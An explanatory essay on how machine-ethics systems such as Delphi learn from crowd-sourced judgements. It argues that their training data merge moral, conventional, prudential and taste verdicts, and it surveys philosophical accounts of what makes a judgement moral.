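# Crowd-sourced moral judgements in machine ethics and the moral/conventional distinction

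## How lay judgements became training data for machine ethics

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build programs that judge acts as right or wrong, or act on such judgements. Many of these programs learn from ordinary people. Researchers collect hundreds of thousands of verdicts on everyday acts from paid online workers and forum users, and a model learns to predict what people would think of acts outside the collection. A typical verdict is a few words long, such as "it's bad", and people use those words for very different things.

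Many people would call it bad to hit a stranger in the street, wear pyjamas to a funeral, drink a large glass of milk when lactose intolerant, or paint a house a colour that the neighbours find ugly.

Calling the blow bad is a moral judgement. The act wrongs the stranger, and it would seem to do so even if no one had made a rule against it. The objection to the pyjamas appeals to a conventional rule, which holds only because a group follows it or an authority set it. If the family had asked the mourners to come in pyjamas, the objection would no longer apply. Calling the milk bad is a prudential judgement that the act is unwise for the person who does it, who is the only one to get a stomach ache. The colour of the house is a matter of taste, on which people may differ without anyone being mistaken.

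An act can be both morally wrong and unconventional. Someone who wears pyjamas to insult the widow wrongs her as well as breaking a dress code. Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about whether there is a sharp line between morality and convention, and the designers of Delphi, the best-known system of this kind, cite the doubters. Still, the four verdicts above rest on different grounds, and nobody could tell which from the word "bad" alone. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about "should" in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the pupil wants, what the pupil is trying to achieve, or what the rules require, and they count only the last as a question that could be ethical.

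How much this matters depends on what a system does with its verdicts. A program that only reports public opinion can lump the four acts together without doing much harm, but one that acts needs a different response to each. It might step in to stop the blow, mention the custom about funerals, warn the milk drinker but leave the decision to them, and keep quiet about the paint. *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) named conversational agents and caregiver robots among the systems it hoped to make safe, and a caregiver robot that responded to a patient's glass of milk as it would to an assault would be dangerous. Some software already acts on Delphi's verdicts, though with less at stake. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues) mentions agents in a text-based game that use Delphi to avoid harmful actions. It also reports a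 test with a story generator, which keeps the candidate sentences that Delphi ranks as most morally positive.

### Rules from theory and examples from people

There are two broad ways to give a machine a morality. In a top-down approach, the designers choose general principles and the program derives its verdicts from them. The principles might come from philosophy, such as Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, act only on rules you could want everyone to follow), from religion, or from a professional code such as the Hippocratic Oath. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, are the best-known example.

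Principles are easy to write down but hard to apply. "Thou shalt not kill" needs exceptions for self-defence and for killing mosquitoes. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people, and neither rule determines which should take priority. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made this argument about robots in 1994, and Etzioni later joined the Delphi team.

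In a bottom-up approach, designers collect people's verdicts on many particular acts and use a learning algorithm to find the pattern. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. The first is that attempts to write intelligence down as logical rules proved brittle, while nearly all the success of modern AI has come from learning by example. The second is that researchers who pick the principles impose their own values on the system, whereas using a large collection of other people's views gives them less scope to do so.

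The technical reason is the stronger of the two. Somebody still has to choose which acts to ask about, whom to ask and what answers to allow. Jiang and colleagues concede that some value-laden choices were inevitable, and they deliberately made one when they added a dataset of prejudiced social media posts to counter racism and sexism. The less visible choice that matters most here is to ask people what is good and bad, because a bottom-up designer who does so inherits whatever they meant by those words. A top-down designer has to say what counts as a moral principle, so funeral dress stays out of the system unless the theory includes it.

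### From the Moral Machine to Delphi

The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, made crowd-sourced ethics famous. Its website showed visitors crashes that a self-driving car could not avoid and asked them who should be spared. The survey gathered about 40 million decisions. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats it as the standard example of a data-based approach to ethics and reports philosophers' usual objection that ethics should not rest on observing and classifying what people do.

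*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts how researchers moved quickly from surveying people's moral choices to treating those choices as something for a model to reproduce. In 2017 Sütfeld and colleagues suggested that ethical models for self-driving cars should aim to match what humans decide in the same situation. In 2018 Kim and colleagues built a hierarchical Bayesian model and tested it against Moral Machine data. This kind of statistical model estimates the values of each individual and the group together, so it can infer the values of someone who answered only a few questions.

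Lay judgements were attractive partly because there was no other agreed target. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that there are measurable criteria for a good thermostat, and that a picture either shows a certain animal or does not. Moral machines have no such standard. The survey considers using experts in ethics instead, because the majority may be mistaken or self-serving. But it also warns against overstating the difficulty, because lay people and experts largely agree on how to behave in many areas of life. Asking the public therefore looked safe enough for easy cases.

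The Moral Machine's cases were hard, but they were all about who lives and who dies, so hardly anyone would mistake them for questions of etiquette. Judgements that mixed morality with convention became a problem when researchers moved from car crashes to everyday life.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, presented the ETHICS dataset, in which models must predict widespread moral judgements about short texts on justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The commonsense scenarios are meant to be uncontroversial, so they leave out mercy killing and capital punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the ability to predict such judgements could help steer chatbots and, eventually, agents that learn by trial and error. ETHICS sorts ethical questions by theory, separating duties from well-being, for example, but has no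 category for manners or prudence.

In October 2021, a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released a paper on Delphi, together with a public website where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. Newspapers covered it widely, often for its mistakes, and critics replied within weeks. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) compared Delphi to the Moral Machine as another attempt to use the "wisdom of the crowd", and noted a disclaimer on the website that its outputs should not be used as advice for humans. The Delphi team later took 78,131 of the website visitors' queries, most of them about gender, race and other social identities, paid workers to correct the answers, and used the result to train an improved version, Delphi+.

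In 2021 Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "demonstrates strong moral reasoning capabilities". They made more modest claims in a reworked paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted in December 2024 and published in 2025. There they describe a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and they say plainly that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They used "moral" broadly throughout. The 2021 paper defined morality as "socially constructed expectations about acceptability and preference", which covers dress codes and arguably paint colours. It also contrasted "universal" offences, such as killing an animal, with "conventional" ones, such as ignoring a phone call, but the designers did not build this distinction into the labels.

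### How Delphi turns a sentence into a verdict

Delphi takes English text as input. The text can describe an act ("driving a friend to the airport"), ask a question ("can I drive a friend to the airport without a license?") or make a claim ("women cannot be scientists"). Claims get a yes-or-no answer with a short comment, such as "no, women can". Descriptions of acts and questions about them get what the designers call a free-form answer, which is the output relevant to the dispute. The 2021 release had a third mode, which compared two acts and picked the more acceptable one, but the team later set it aside as not an intended use.

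The underlying model is T5-11B, a Google language model that takes in text and produces text. It has 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Before any training on ethics, researchers had trained it further on common-sense questions about physical objects, social situations and what is likely to happen next, which produced an intermediate model called UNICORN. The designers started from UNICORN because they thought moral verdicts depend on ordinary knowledge. For example, one has to know what electricity does to see why nobody should ask a child to touch a live socket with a coin. This reasoning is sensible, but the extra stage made very little measurable difference. When the team started from plain T5-11B instead, accuracy on the three-way label was the same, 80.4%.

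Next comes the moral training. The team trained the model on Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that they assembled from existing crowd-sourced datasets. It took about three days on Google's specialised chips and passed over the data four times. Each free-form example pairs an act with two answers, and the finished model produces the same two for any new act. One answer is the three-way label, which classifies the act as positive, discretionary (up to the individual) or negative. The other is a free-text verdict of a few words. Some examples that Jiang and colleagues published in 2021 show how the two fit together:

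| Act | Three-way label | Free-text verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a friend in need | positive | "It's good" |
| Ignoring an unknown phone call | discretionary | "It's okay" |
| Driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car | negative | "It's bad" |
| Mowing the lawn with a broken mower | negative | "It's bad" |
| Mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour | negative | "It's rude" |
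| Wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral | negative | "It's rude" |
| Cleaning a toilet bowl with a shirt | negative | "It's unsanitary" |

The discretionary label separates personal choices, such as matters of taste, from bad acts. The scheme has no separate label for breaches of convention or prudence, so it labels wearing a loud shirt to a funeral, cleaning a toilet unhygienically and driving a stolen car all as "negative".

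The free text recovers some of the information lost in the label, since "rude" and "unsanitary" suggest different objections, but it is unreliable. In the table, the stolen car and the broken mower get the same words as well as the same label, while stealing from a neighbour is treated as bad manners. The designers picked these few examples to show how well the model handles context, so they cannot show how often this happens. There is reason to expect it, though, because for examples from three of the four main source datasets, the team generated the verdict phrases from the good-or-bad label instead of having annotators write them as comments on the act. Phrases generated this way carry no information about why anyone objected.

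Delphi's source data did contain some of the reasons behind the judgements. Annotators of Social Chemistry, the largest source, had labelled its rules of thumb (short crowd-written norms) on twelve attributes, including cultural pressure and legality. Delphi's designers based the three-way label only on the attribute for overall judgement.

The 2025 paper also reintroduces some top-down rules. A variant called Delphi-Hybrid rephrases a query, breaks it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It then adds verdicts from hand-written rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Because some of these verdicts will contradict each other, a solver looks for the consistent set with the greatest total weight, and a majority vote within that set gives the answer. Delphi's verdict on the whole query has a weight of 3, and each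 rule has a weight of 1.

Gert's principles cover killing, pain, disability and deception, but not clothing. A designer could therefore use rules like these to flag which negative verdicts concern harm to others. Delphi-Hybrid instead uses them mainly to correct answers to strange or extreme queries, and its final output is still positive, neutral or negative.

### What the training estimates

Delphi learns by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the desired answer attached. Talat and colleagues set out the mathematics. The dataset is a list of pairs $(s_n, j_n)$, where $s_n$ describes a situation and $j_n$ is the judgement that goes with it. For any situation, the model assigns a probability to each possible judgement, written $p(j \mid s)$ and read as "the probability of judgement $j$ given situation $s$". Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum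 as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

The sum adds up one penalty per example. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the judgement in the data a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

Suppose that ten people judge wearing pyjamas to the funeral, eight calling it negative and two discretionary, and that all ten answers go into the data. If the model gives "negative" a probability of $p$ and "discretionary" the rest, its total penalty is $-8\log p - 2\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p = 0.8$. The best the model can do is therefore to reproduce the split among the people who answered. Talat and colleagues point out that even a model that did this perfectly would only give the results of a poll of the population behind the data, at the time the data were collected. The Delphi team would accept this as a description of their aim, since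 they call their approach descriptive, meaning that it concerns what people judge and leaves open what is right.

But a poll about what, exactly? Assume for simplicity that each negative verdict has one main ground. The probability of a negative verdict then splits into four parts:

$$p(\text{negative} \mid s) = p(\text{moral} \mid s) + p(\text{conventional} \mid s) + p(\text{prudential} \mid s) + p(\text{taste} \mid s)$$

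The three-way label records how people judge an act, but not whether they consider it a moral or a conventional wrong. If 90% of people condemn one act as cruel and 90% condemn another as bad manners, the model's training target is 0.9 for both, and training does not penalise the model for treating them as the same kind of wrong.

A model trained with one label for moral, conventional, prudential and taste judgements may still distinguish between them. Before a language model sees its first moral example, it has processed a vast amount of ordinary text in which words such as "hit" and "pyjamas" appear in very different contexts. The distinction might therefore survive inside the model or show up in its free text, even though the label cannot express it. Training might instead have produced a single scale of disapproval, on which assault and wearing a loud shirt differ only in degree. The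 formula is compatible with either outcome, so it leaves open what the model learns from the shared label.

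## What the training data contain

Norm Bank's verdicts come from datasets that earlier projects built, some for quite different purposes. The meaning of "negative" in Norm Bank therefore depends on what those projects asked their workers to do.

### Four datasets, mostly one

Jiang and colleagues give the size of each source in their 2025 paper. Talat and colleagues point out that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied judgements for all four sources.

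| Source | Judgements in Norm Bank | Share | Origin of the acts | What the workers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1.5 million | 89% | Reddit posts, an advice column, very short stories | wrote rules of thumb about each situation and rated the act in each rule |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 8.5% | stories by the workers, based on Social Chemistry | wrote seven-sentence stories with "moral" and "immoral" acts |
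| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | 1.7% | social media posts | said whether a post was offensive, meant to offend or sexual, and whom it targeted |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | 1.2% | short scenarios, partly crowd-sourced | labelled clear-cut cases as ethical or unethical |

The 2021 release also used a fifth collection, which Lourie, Le Bras and Choi describe in *SCRUPLES*. It supplied pairs of acts for the comparison mode that the Delphi team later set aside.

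Of the four remaining datasets, only ETHICS has readers sorting finished scenarios into ethical and unethical, and it makes up about 1% of Norm Bank. Workers on Social Bias Frames answered questions about whether posts were offensive or sexual. Delphi's designers then rewrote each post as the act of saying or posting it, and labelled the act bad if the post had offensive or lewd implications and good if it didn't. If a worker marked a joke as lewd, the designers labelled telling it as bad, though the worker may not have thought it was.

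In Moral Stories, the labels come from the writing task. Each worker received a prompt and invented a moral act and an immoral one, so nobody had to decide what was wrong with a given act. If the prompt concerned table manners, the bad manners would have been labelled immoral.

These problems matter much less than the contents of Social Chemistry, which supplies 89% of Norm Bank directly. Moral Stories also builds on it, so about 97% of the collection comes from Social Chemistry directly or indirectly.

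Social Chemistry contains only about 292,000 rules of thumb, and Delphi's designers reached the figure of 1.5 million by rewriting. They used the act in each rule both on its own and combined with the situation that had prompted it, and they turned these descriptions into questions such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?" For the yes-or-no mode, they used the rule itself as a statement to accept and generated a reversed version to reject. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". This mode accounts for 478,000 Norm Bank items. The designers also varied the punctuation, capital letters and grammar.

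Each rule became about five training examples on average. This is a sensible way to make a model robust to phrasing, but the extra examples, which cover rules about manners as well as rules about violence, add no information about why anyone objected to an act.

### What Social Chemistry recorded about each rule

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) designed *Social Chemistry 101* to collect social norms, including manners, as well as moral ones, and the project's subtitle mentions "social and moral norms". Their running example is a flatmate who uses a blender at five in the morning. They draw three norms from it: a social norm that it is rude to make loud noises at night, a moral norm that one should be considerate of other people's need for sleep, and what they call an ethical norm, that one should follow household rules for everyone's benefit.

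Descriptions became less exact as later papers reused the data. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) still calls Norm Bank a textbook "about morality and social norms", though it also calls the contents ethical judgements. The 2025 paper introduces Norm Bank as a collection of moral judgements.

Social Chemistry starts from about 100,000 situations. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, describes their four sources. Two are Reddit forums, one where users confess to things they have done and one called "Am I the Asshole", where they describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The others are the advice column *Dear Abby* and a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. People write to advice columns about all sorts of problems, so the dataset probably contains a good deal of practical advice.

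A worker read each situation and wrote rules of thumb that bear on it. Three rules from the confessions forum show how loosely the wording tracks the kind of objection:

- "It's wrong to sleep around."
- "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace."
- "It's rude to mislead people about your health."

The rule about workplace relationships could easily be career advice. The worker called misleading people about one's health "rude", but it is deception, which most moral theories would treat as more than rudeness. Sorting the moral rules from the rest by their vocabulary would therefore misclassify this one.

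But Social Chemistry relied on a form rather than on vocabulary. After a rule was written, a worker, often not the one who wrote it, filled in the form. For the rule as a whole, the worker estimated what share of people would agree with it, identified which person in the situation it applied to, and selected the "moral foundations" it involved. That term comes from a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds, such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. The worker also rated the act itself from very bad to very good, said whether it was legal, and estimated how much cultural pressure there was for or against it.

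The form also asked workers to categorise the rule as morality/ethics, social norms, advice or "it is what it is" (for plain descriptions), and they could choose more than one. So Social Chemistry, the largest source of Delphi's training data, contained a label that separated morality from social norms and advice. Four of the five people who made Social Chemistry later worked on Delphi.

Of the first 52 rules in *social chemestry 101*, a public copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face, 19 have the morality label, eight of them together with another label. The other 33 are social norms, advice or descriptions. The acts that workers rated bad or very bad matter more for this dispute because they become Delphi's negative examples. There are 15 of these acts among the 52, and only six come from rules with the morality label. All 52 rules concern posts from "Am I the Asshole", so the proportions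 in the full dataset may be quite different.

The non-moral rules also cover more than etiquette. One is to keep online accounts secure. Another, which the worker labelled as advice, is that constant complaining is bad. One of the social norms is that it's okay not to care for Christmas.

### Two rules on their way into Norm Bank

For each Social Chemistry rule, Delphi's designers kept the act, the situation, the rating of the act and the words of the verdict. They turned the rating into the three-way label and the words into the free-text answer. In the public copy, for example, the word "wrong" appears both in a rule about a grooming convention, "It's wrong not to get your children haircuts", and in a rule about harm, "It is wrong to hurt your significant other".

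| Attribute | Not getting your children haircuts | Hurting your significant other | Kept for Delphi's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | social norms, advice | morality/ethics | no |
| Moral foundation | care/harm | care/harm | no |
| Rating of the act | bad (−1) | very bad (−2) | yes, as the three-way label |
| Words of the verdict | "wrong" | "It is wrong" | yes, as free text |
| Cultural pressure | against | strongly against | no |
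| Expected agreement | over 99% | over 99% | no |
| Legality | legal | legal | no |

The methods section of the 2025 paper does not explain how five ratings became three labels, but the obvious way is to merge "bad" with "very bad". Both acts would then be labelled negative, with the verdict "wrong", and the conversion would remove all three differences that the form recorded between them.

Keeping the five-point rating would have helped a little in this case, but how bad a worker rates an action is a poor guide to whether the worker considers the rule moral or social. One worker rated starting a relationship with a partner's sibling "very bad" but labelled it as a matter of social norms only. Making fun of other people was rated only "bad", although that rule was labelled both moral and social.

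Something similar happens in the middle of the scale. Social Chemistry's middle rating is "expected / OK", which covers acts that people have to do as well as acts that they may do. For "You should always pay your bills", a worker chose the middle rating, the morality label and strong cultural pressure in favour. Delphi's middle label, however, is "discretionary". If the middle rating maps to the middle label, Delphi learns that paying one's bills is optional, at least according to the label. (Forbes and colleagues do use the word "discretionary", but as a level of cultural pressure.)

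The free text would make up for some of this if it reliably matched the label, but sometimes it doesn't, because the verdict phrase comes from the person who wrote the rule and the rating often comes from someone else. One worker wrote that it is okay to need space from family, and another rated needing that space as bad. Under the procedure Jiang and colleagues describe, this rule would become an example with a negative label and the text "it's okay". Another rule, about being angry with a partner over money, has the text "it's wrong" and a neutral rating.

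Like Delphi, *TrustGPT* (2023), a set of tests for language models, reuses Social Chemistry and reduces its verdicts to broad categories, in this case good, okay and bad. It puts "it's rude", "it's wrong" and "you shouldn't" together under "it's bad". This simplifies scoring but discards even the unreliable hint that the word "rude" provides.

### "More than just moral judgments"

Talat and colleagues made the pooling of different judgements one of their main objections to Delphi. They wrote that the data used to train or test it "frequently contain judgments of other kinds", and gave four examples:

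- Delphi answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk when allergic to soy.
- It answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you're Mormon.
- It gives the same answer, "you shouldn't", about drinking coffee if you're pregnant.
- It calls cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible".

In their view, the soy milk example concerns health, the Mormon's coffee a religious prohibition, and the flag a political position. Calling all of them descriptive morality conflates several types of judgement, not all of which are obviously moral.

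Of these examples, only the soy milk is a case that nearly everyone would agree to take out of morality. Drinking it harms nobody but the drinker, and the only complaint is that it is unwise. Coffee in pregnancy is less clear. Talat and colleagues treat it as a health question, but someone who objects to it may be thinking of the child. A Mormon may regard keeping the prohibition as a duty to God or as part of a promise, which makes it at least as serious to them as an ordinary moral duty. Plenty of people would also call it morally wrong to clean a toilet with their flag, and whether they are using "moral" correctly is a matter for the philosophical accounts and the experiments.

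The evidence for the objection is also indirect, because all four examples are answers that Delphi gave, while the objection concerns what the data contain. A model can produce a prudential verdict without having seen many, by applying "bad" to a new case. Talat and colleagues give no counts, so "frequently" is an impression. The Social Chemistry rows supply some of the missing evidence. They contain rules that the project's own workers filed as advice, such as the one about online accounts, and acts such as constant complaining that would enter Norm Bank as negative. Talat and colleagues are right that the training data contain non-moral judgements, and the small sample above offers some support for their claim that these are frequent.

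Talat and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that in 2021 the Delphi team printed a selection of the model's answers and put in bold those that three of its members considered approximately correct. The answer about coffee in pregnancy was in bold, so the designers were counting a piece of health advice as a success for a model of moral judgement.

The ambiguity of "should", which the homework example illustrated, enters the data in two ways. First, the workers used the word in several senses. "You shouldn't expect your kids to view you as a hero" reads as a tip for avoiding disappointment, and the worker labelled it as advice. "You should keep your family company" was labelled as a social norm. Second, the designers added more ambiguity when they turned descriptions of acts into questions beginning with "Should I". If they did this to the rule about secure accounts, computing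 advice became the question "Should I keep my online accounts secure?", with nothing to show that "should" here is about protecting oneself.

Even a "should" that refers to rules is not always a moral one. "You should follow household rules" can cover arbitrary rules, such as who sits where at dinner.

### The designers' defence

Jiang and colleagues answer this kind of objection in one sentence of the 2025 paper. They point to recent work in moral psychology arguing that there is "no conceptually coherent distinction between moral and social conventional norms", and in line with that work they take "an inclusive approach" to what goes into Norm Bank.

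They cite three works. One is a 2018 chapter by the philosopher Stephen Stich in a handbook of moral epistemology, the study of how people know what is right. Another is a 2015 article by Daniel Fessler and colleagues on how moral judgements vary with context in seven societies. The third is a 2007 article by Daniel Kelly, Stich, Fessler and two others on harm, emotion and the moral/conventional distinction. Stich wrote or co-wrote all three and Fessler co-wrote two, so the works are not independent. This overlap is no reason to think them mistaken, and later sections examine their evidence. The next question is whether one label would be enough if they were entirely right.

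The citation does support including both kinds of norm, which is reasonable if nobody can say where morality stops and convention starts. Any attempt to filter out the conventional rules would then be arbitrary, and a designer who removed everything about clothes or noise might remove some moral judgements too.

A dataset can keep every item and still record what kind each one is, even when the kinds have no sharp boundary between them. Social Chemistry did this. A worker who thought a rule was both moral and social could choose both, and in the public copy the category attribute has fifteen different values, which is the number of ways to choose at least one of four options. The designers' sentence explains why Norm Bank contains manners, but not why they dropped the category.

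The defence is also narrower than the objection, because it covers only moral and social-conventional norms, not prudence, health or taste. Someone who doubts that there is a deep difference between cruelty and bad manners can still think that drinking soy milk with an allergy is a different matter from both. The defence therefore does not answer this example, the clearest that Talat and colleagues give.

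### Would separate labels be better?

The traditional view in moral psychology is that moral wrongs share a cluster of features. They typically involve harm or unfairness, they would still be wrong if the relevant authority allowed them (authority independence), and they would be wrong in other places and times (generalisability). On this view, breaches of convention have none of these features. Critics can challenge the distinction by arguing that an act can have some of these features without the others.

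Some plausible answers for four acts show what this would look like:

| Act | Does it harm or endanger anyone? | Still wrong if the authority allowed it? | Still wrong in other places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a stranger | yes | yes | yes |
| Wearing pyjamas to a funeral | no | no | no |
| Driving on the left in France | yes | no | no |
| Cleaning a toilet with the national flag, as a devout patriot sees it | no | yes | yes |

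Three yes-or-no features allow $2^3 = 8$ combinations. If the traditional view is right, nearly all acts that people condemn fall into the first two rows of the table, so one additional label, "moral" or "conventional", would capture all three features. If the doubters are right, the last two rows are common, other combinations may be too, and describing an act takes up to three labels.

The defence has a problem whether or not the features cluster together. If they do, its premise is false and Norm Bank needs one more label; if they don't, its premise may be true, but Norm Bank needs several more. In both cases, the label "negative" covers every row of the table. If correct, the research that Jiang and colleagues cite would be a good reason to stop asking workers whether a rule is "moral", and an equally good reason to ask them separately about harm, authority and whether the rule holds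 in other places.

The separate answers would also be useful. A system moved from one country to another has to identify which of its verdicts still apply, and a workplace assistant has to identify which objections no longer hold when the manager changes the rule. For some purposes one label is enough. The story generator that picks the most morally positive sentence needs only a ranking, and a mistake about manners there does little harm.

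A defender of pooling could reply that if people have no stable idea of whether an act would be wrong elsewhere, their answers would only be noise. This objection has some merit. The worker who annotated the haircut rule linked it to care and harm, the same moral foundation as for hurting a partner, and expected more than 99% of people to agree that skipping haircuts is wrong. The worker who annotated "It's wrong to make fun of other people" expected only about half to agree. A worker also labelled hurting a partner as legal, although many forms of it are illegal. Each of these labels is one worker's guess, and a designer would be right to distrust them individually.

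But the same is true of the rating that Delphi's designers did keep, which came from the same form. The doubters can hardly argue that such questions have no meaningful answers, because researchers who study how moral judgements depend on context have to ask people whether an act is still wrong when the context changes.

Choosing the features does bring in some theory, which working bottom-up was meant to avoid. But Social Chemistry had already used moral foundations theory, and merging bad manners with violence in a three-way label is also a choice. Asking people whether an act would be wrong if it were permitted still leaves the answer to them.

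*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a dataset for judging chatbots' replies, already gives each rule several labels. It attaches rules of thumb to the replies and labels how widely people share each rule, how severe a violation would be, and which moral foundations the rule involves. Neither this dataset nor Social Chemistry has labels for authority independence or generalisability. Social Chemistry's legality attribute records whether an act is legal, but not whether an illegal act would be wrong if the law allowed it. Its attribute for expected agreement comes closer to generalisability, but a rule that everyone supports in one country can have no support in another.

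So a designer could restore the category labels to most of Norm Bank from the public files, but would have to collect new data on the other two features. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules, so asking one worker per rule two more questions would add about 584,000 answers to the more than 4.5 million that Forbes and colleagues had already gathered.

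## Philosophical accounts of what makes a judgement moral

To decide which rules to label as moral, Social Chemistry's workers needed some idea of what "morality" covers, which philosophers spent much of the later twentieth century trying to define. The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" can mean the opposite of either "immoral" or "non-moral". In the first sense, a moral judgement is a correct or justified one. In the second, it is a judgement that belongs to morality rather than to prudence, law or taste, and it may well be mistaken.

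The complaint about Delphi's training data is that they contain non-moral judgements, so "moral" here is the opposite of "non-moral", not of "immoral". "Parents should beat disobedient children" is a moral judgement in this sense, though many people would call it immoral. "It's bad to drink soy milk if you're allergic to soy" is sound advice but probably not a moral judgement. The two senses are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, some psychologists offer evidence that a judgement is moral rather than conventional and then write as though they had shown it to be true.

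Frankena also distinguished definitions of "moral" that describe how people use the word from those that propose a better way to use it. A descriptive definition can be shown wrong by how people ordinarily speak, but a proposed one can be acceptable despite some odd results if the new concept is useful. In *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, the handbook chapter that Delphi's designers cite, Stich (2019) warns that people who stipulate a meaning for "moral judgement" cannot assume that their findings hold for moral judgements in the ordinary sense. The 2021 Delphi paper's definition of morality, as expectations about acceptability and preference, looks like such a stipulation. A model could predict those expectations perfectly and still be poor at moral judgement as most people understand it.

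### Criteria of form

Most of the proposed criteria are formal, meaning they put no limits on what a moral rule can be about. The most discussed criterion came from R. M. Hare, whose book *The Language of Morals* (1952) started much of the debate. Hare held that moral rules are universalisable, meaning they contain no names or other terms that single out an individual, so they apply to everyone who fits the description. The description can be as peculiar as one likes, so a rule for people with four left-handed grandparents would meet this criterion.

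Unfortunately, rules of etiquette also meet Hare's criterion. "At a funeral where the custom is to wear black, wear black" names no individual and applies to everyone in that situation. The psychologists who borrowed Hare's idea asked instead whether an act would be wrong in other places and times. Their test excludes the funeral rule, since nobody has to wear black where the custom is white, but it is no longer Hare's criterion.

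Universalisability may also exclude too much. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student could conclude that he ought to stay without thinking that everyone in his position ought to, and his conclusion would still seem to be a moral judgement. In 1957, Alasdair MacIntyre drew on Sartre to argue that many moral judgements are not universalisable.

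Hare's other criterion was prescriptivity. On this view, anyone who accepts that they ought to visit their parents accepts a command to themselves and is committed to acting on it when the occasion arises. Weakness of will is the obvious counterexample, because plenty of people sincerely think they ought to visit their parents and don't. Judgements about table manners also guide behaviour, so prescriptivity would not exclude them from the moral judgements.

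Other philosophers proposed that people treat moral principles as overriding, so that morality takes precedence over anything it conflicts with. Stich bets that most people would consider it more serious to turn up naked at one's grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. Nobody had tested this, but he is very likely right. A defender could correctly reply that how serious a breach is doesn't determine which principle takes precedence in a conflict. But convention may sometimes take precedence too, since a mourner who had lost their clothes would probably take a stranger's coat without asking, and few people would object.

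Alan Gewirth's criterion was that moral obligations are categorical, meaning that people cannot escape them by appealing to their own desires or opinions, or to institutional practices. Philippa Foot showed that applying regardless of people's desires does not distinguish moral rules from other rules. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), she compared them with rules of etiquette, such as the rule that an invitation written in the third person should get a reply in the third person. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks it is nonsense and has no wish to follow it. Foot thought one could still ask whether such a guest has any reason to obey, and that one could ask the same about morality.

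*Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses a similar puzzle about a guest who hates fancy dress yet seems to have a reason to wear a costume to a fancy-dress ball. It reports one answer, that manners are morally important. Karen Stohr holds that principles of manners are moral principles, and Sarah Buss that good manners play an essential part in moral life. If they are right, "it's rude" is already a kind of moral verdict, and there is less wrong with pooling judgements of rudeness with moral judgements. Their view is plausible for the general principle that one should treat people with consideration, but much less so for the grammar of invitations, since a host and guest who both preferred "you" could be just as considerate.

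The remaining part of Gewirth's criterion, about institutional practices, is close to authority independence. Hooker (2017) gives the best counterexample to it in *What makes a judgement a moral judgement*. The example is a hypothetical group of people who believe that the only moral requirements are the ones their society has actually agreed to, so that a new agreement would change what is right. Hooker finds this theory immensely implausible, but it is recognisably a theory of morality, and its followers make moral judgements that depend on an institution.

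### Criteria of content

Perhaps subject matter can distinguish moral judgements from others, even though form can't. Stephen Toulmin held that a concern for the harmony of society is part of what "moral" means. Kurt Baier required moral rules to be for the good of everyone alike. Frankena set a weaker requirement, that a morality take account of how actions affect other people, as seen from those people's own point of view.

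A code that serves only one nation fails Baier's condition. Most people would want to call such a code immoral, which they can't do if it is non-moral. Frankena's condition avoids this problem. Stich notes that even "Nazi ethics" meets it, since that code requires people to consider the effects of their actions on fellow Germans. This result is unpleasant but correct, because a definition that admitted only decent judgements would distinguish moral judgements from immoral ones rather than from non-moral ones.

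Toulmin's condition does not easily distinguish morality from manners, because manners also keep a society harmonious. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, whose experiments made the moral/conventional distinction famous, counted nearly the same feature, an appeal to social coordination, as a sign that a judgement is conventional rather than moral.

Requiring moral judgements to concern other people's welfare excludes some judgements that seem moral. Hooker gives the examples of someone who thinks it wrong to destroy an especially beautiful tree or statue even if nobody would ever see it again, and someone who thinks people should not act in ways incompatible with their self-respect. He considers a looser condition, that moral judgements rest on some relation between the person acting and other things in the universe, but concedes that it is too loose because law, etiquette and club rules also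 meet it.

Each criterion would give annotators a different question to answer, and few of the answers are in Social Chemistry:

| Criterion | Question for annotators | Nearest label in Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Universalisability | Does the rule apply to anyone in this position, whoever they are? | none |
| Prescriptivity | Do you follow the rule yourself? | none |
| Overridingness | Does the rule win when it conflicts with other rules or goals? | the rating from very bad to very good, which measures something else |
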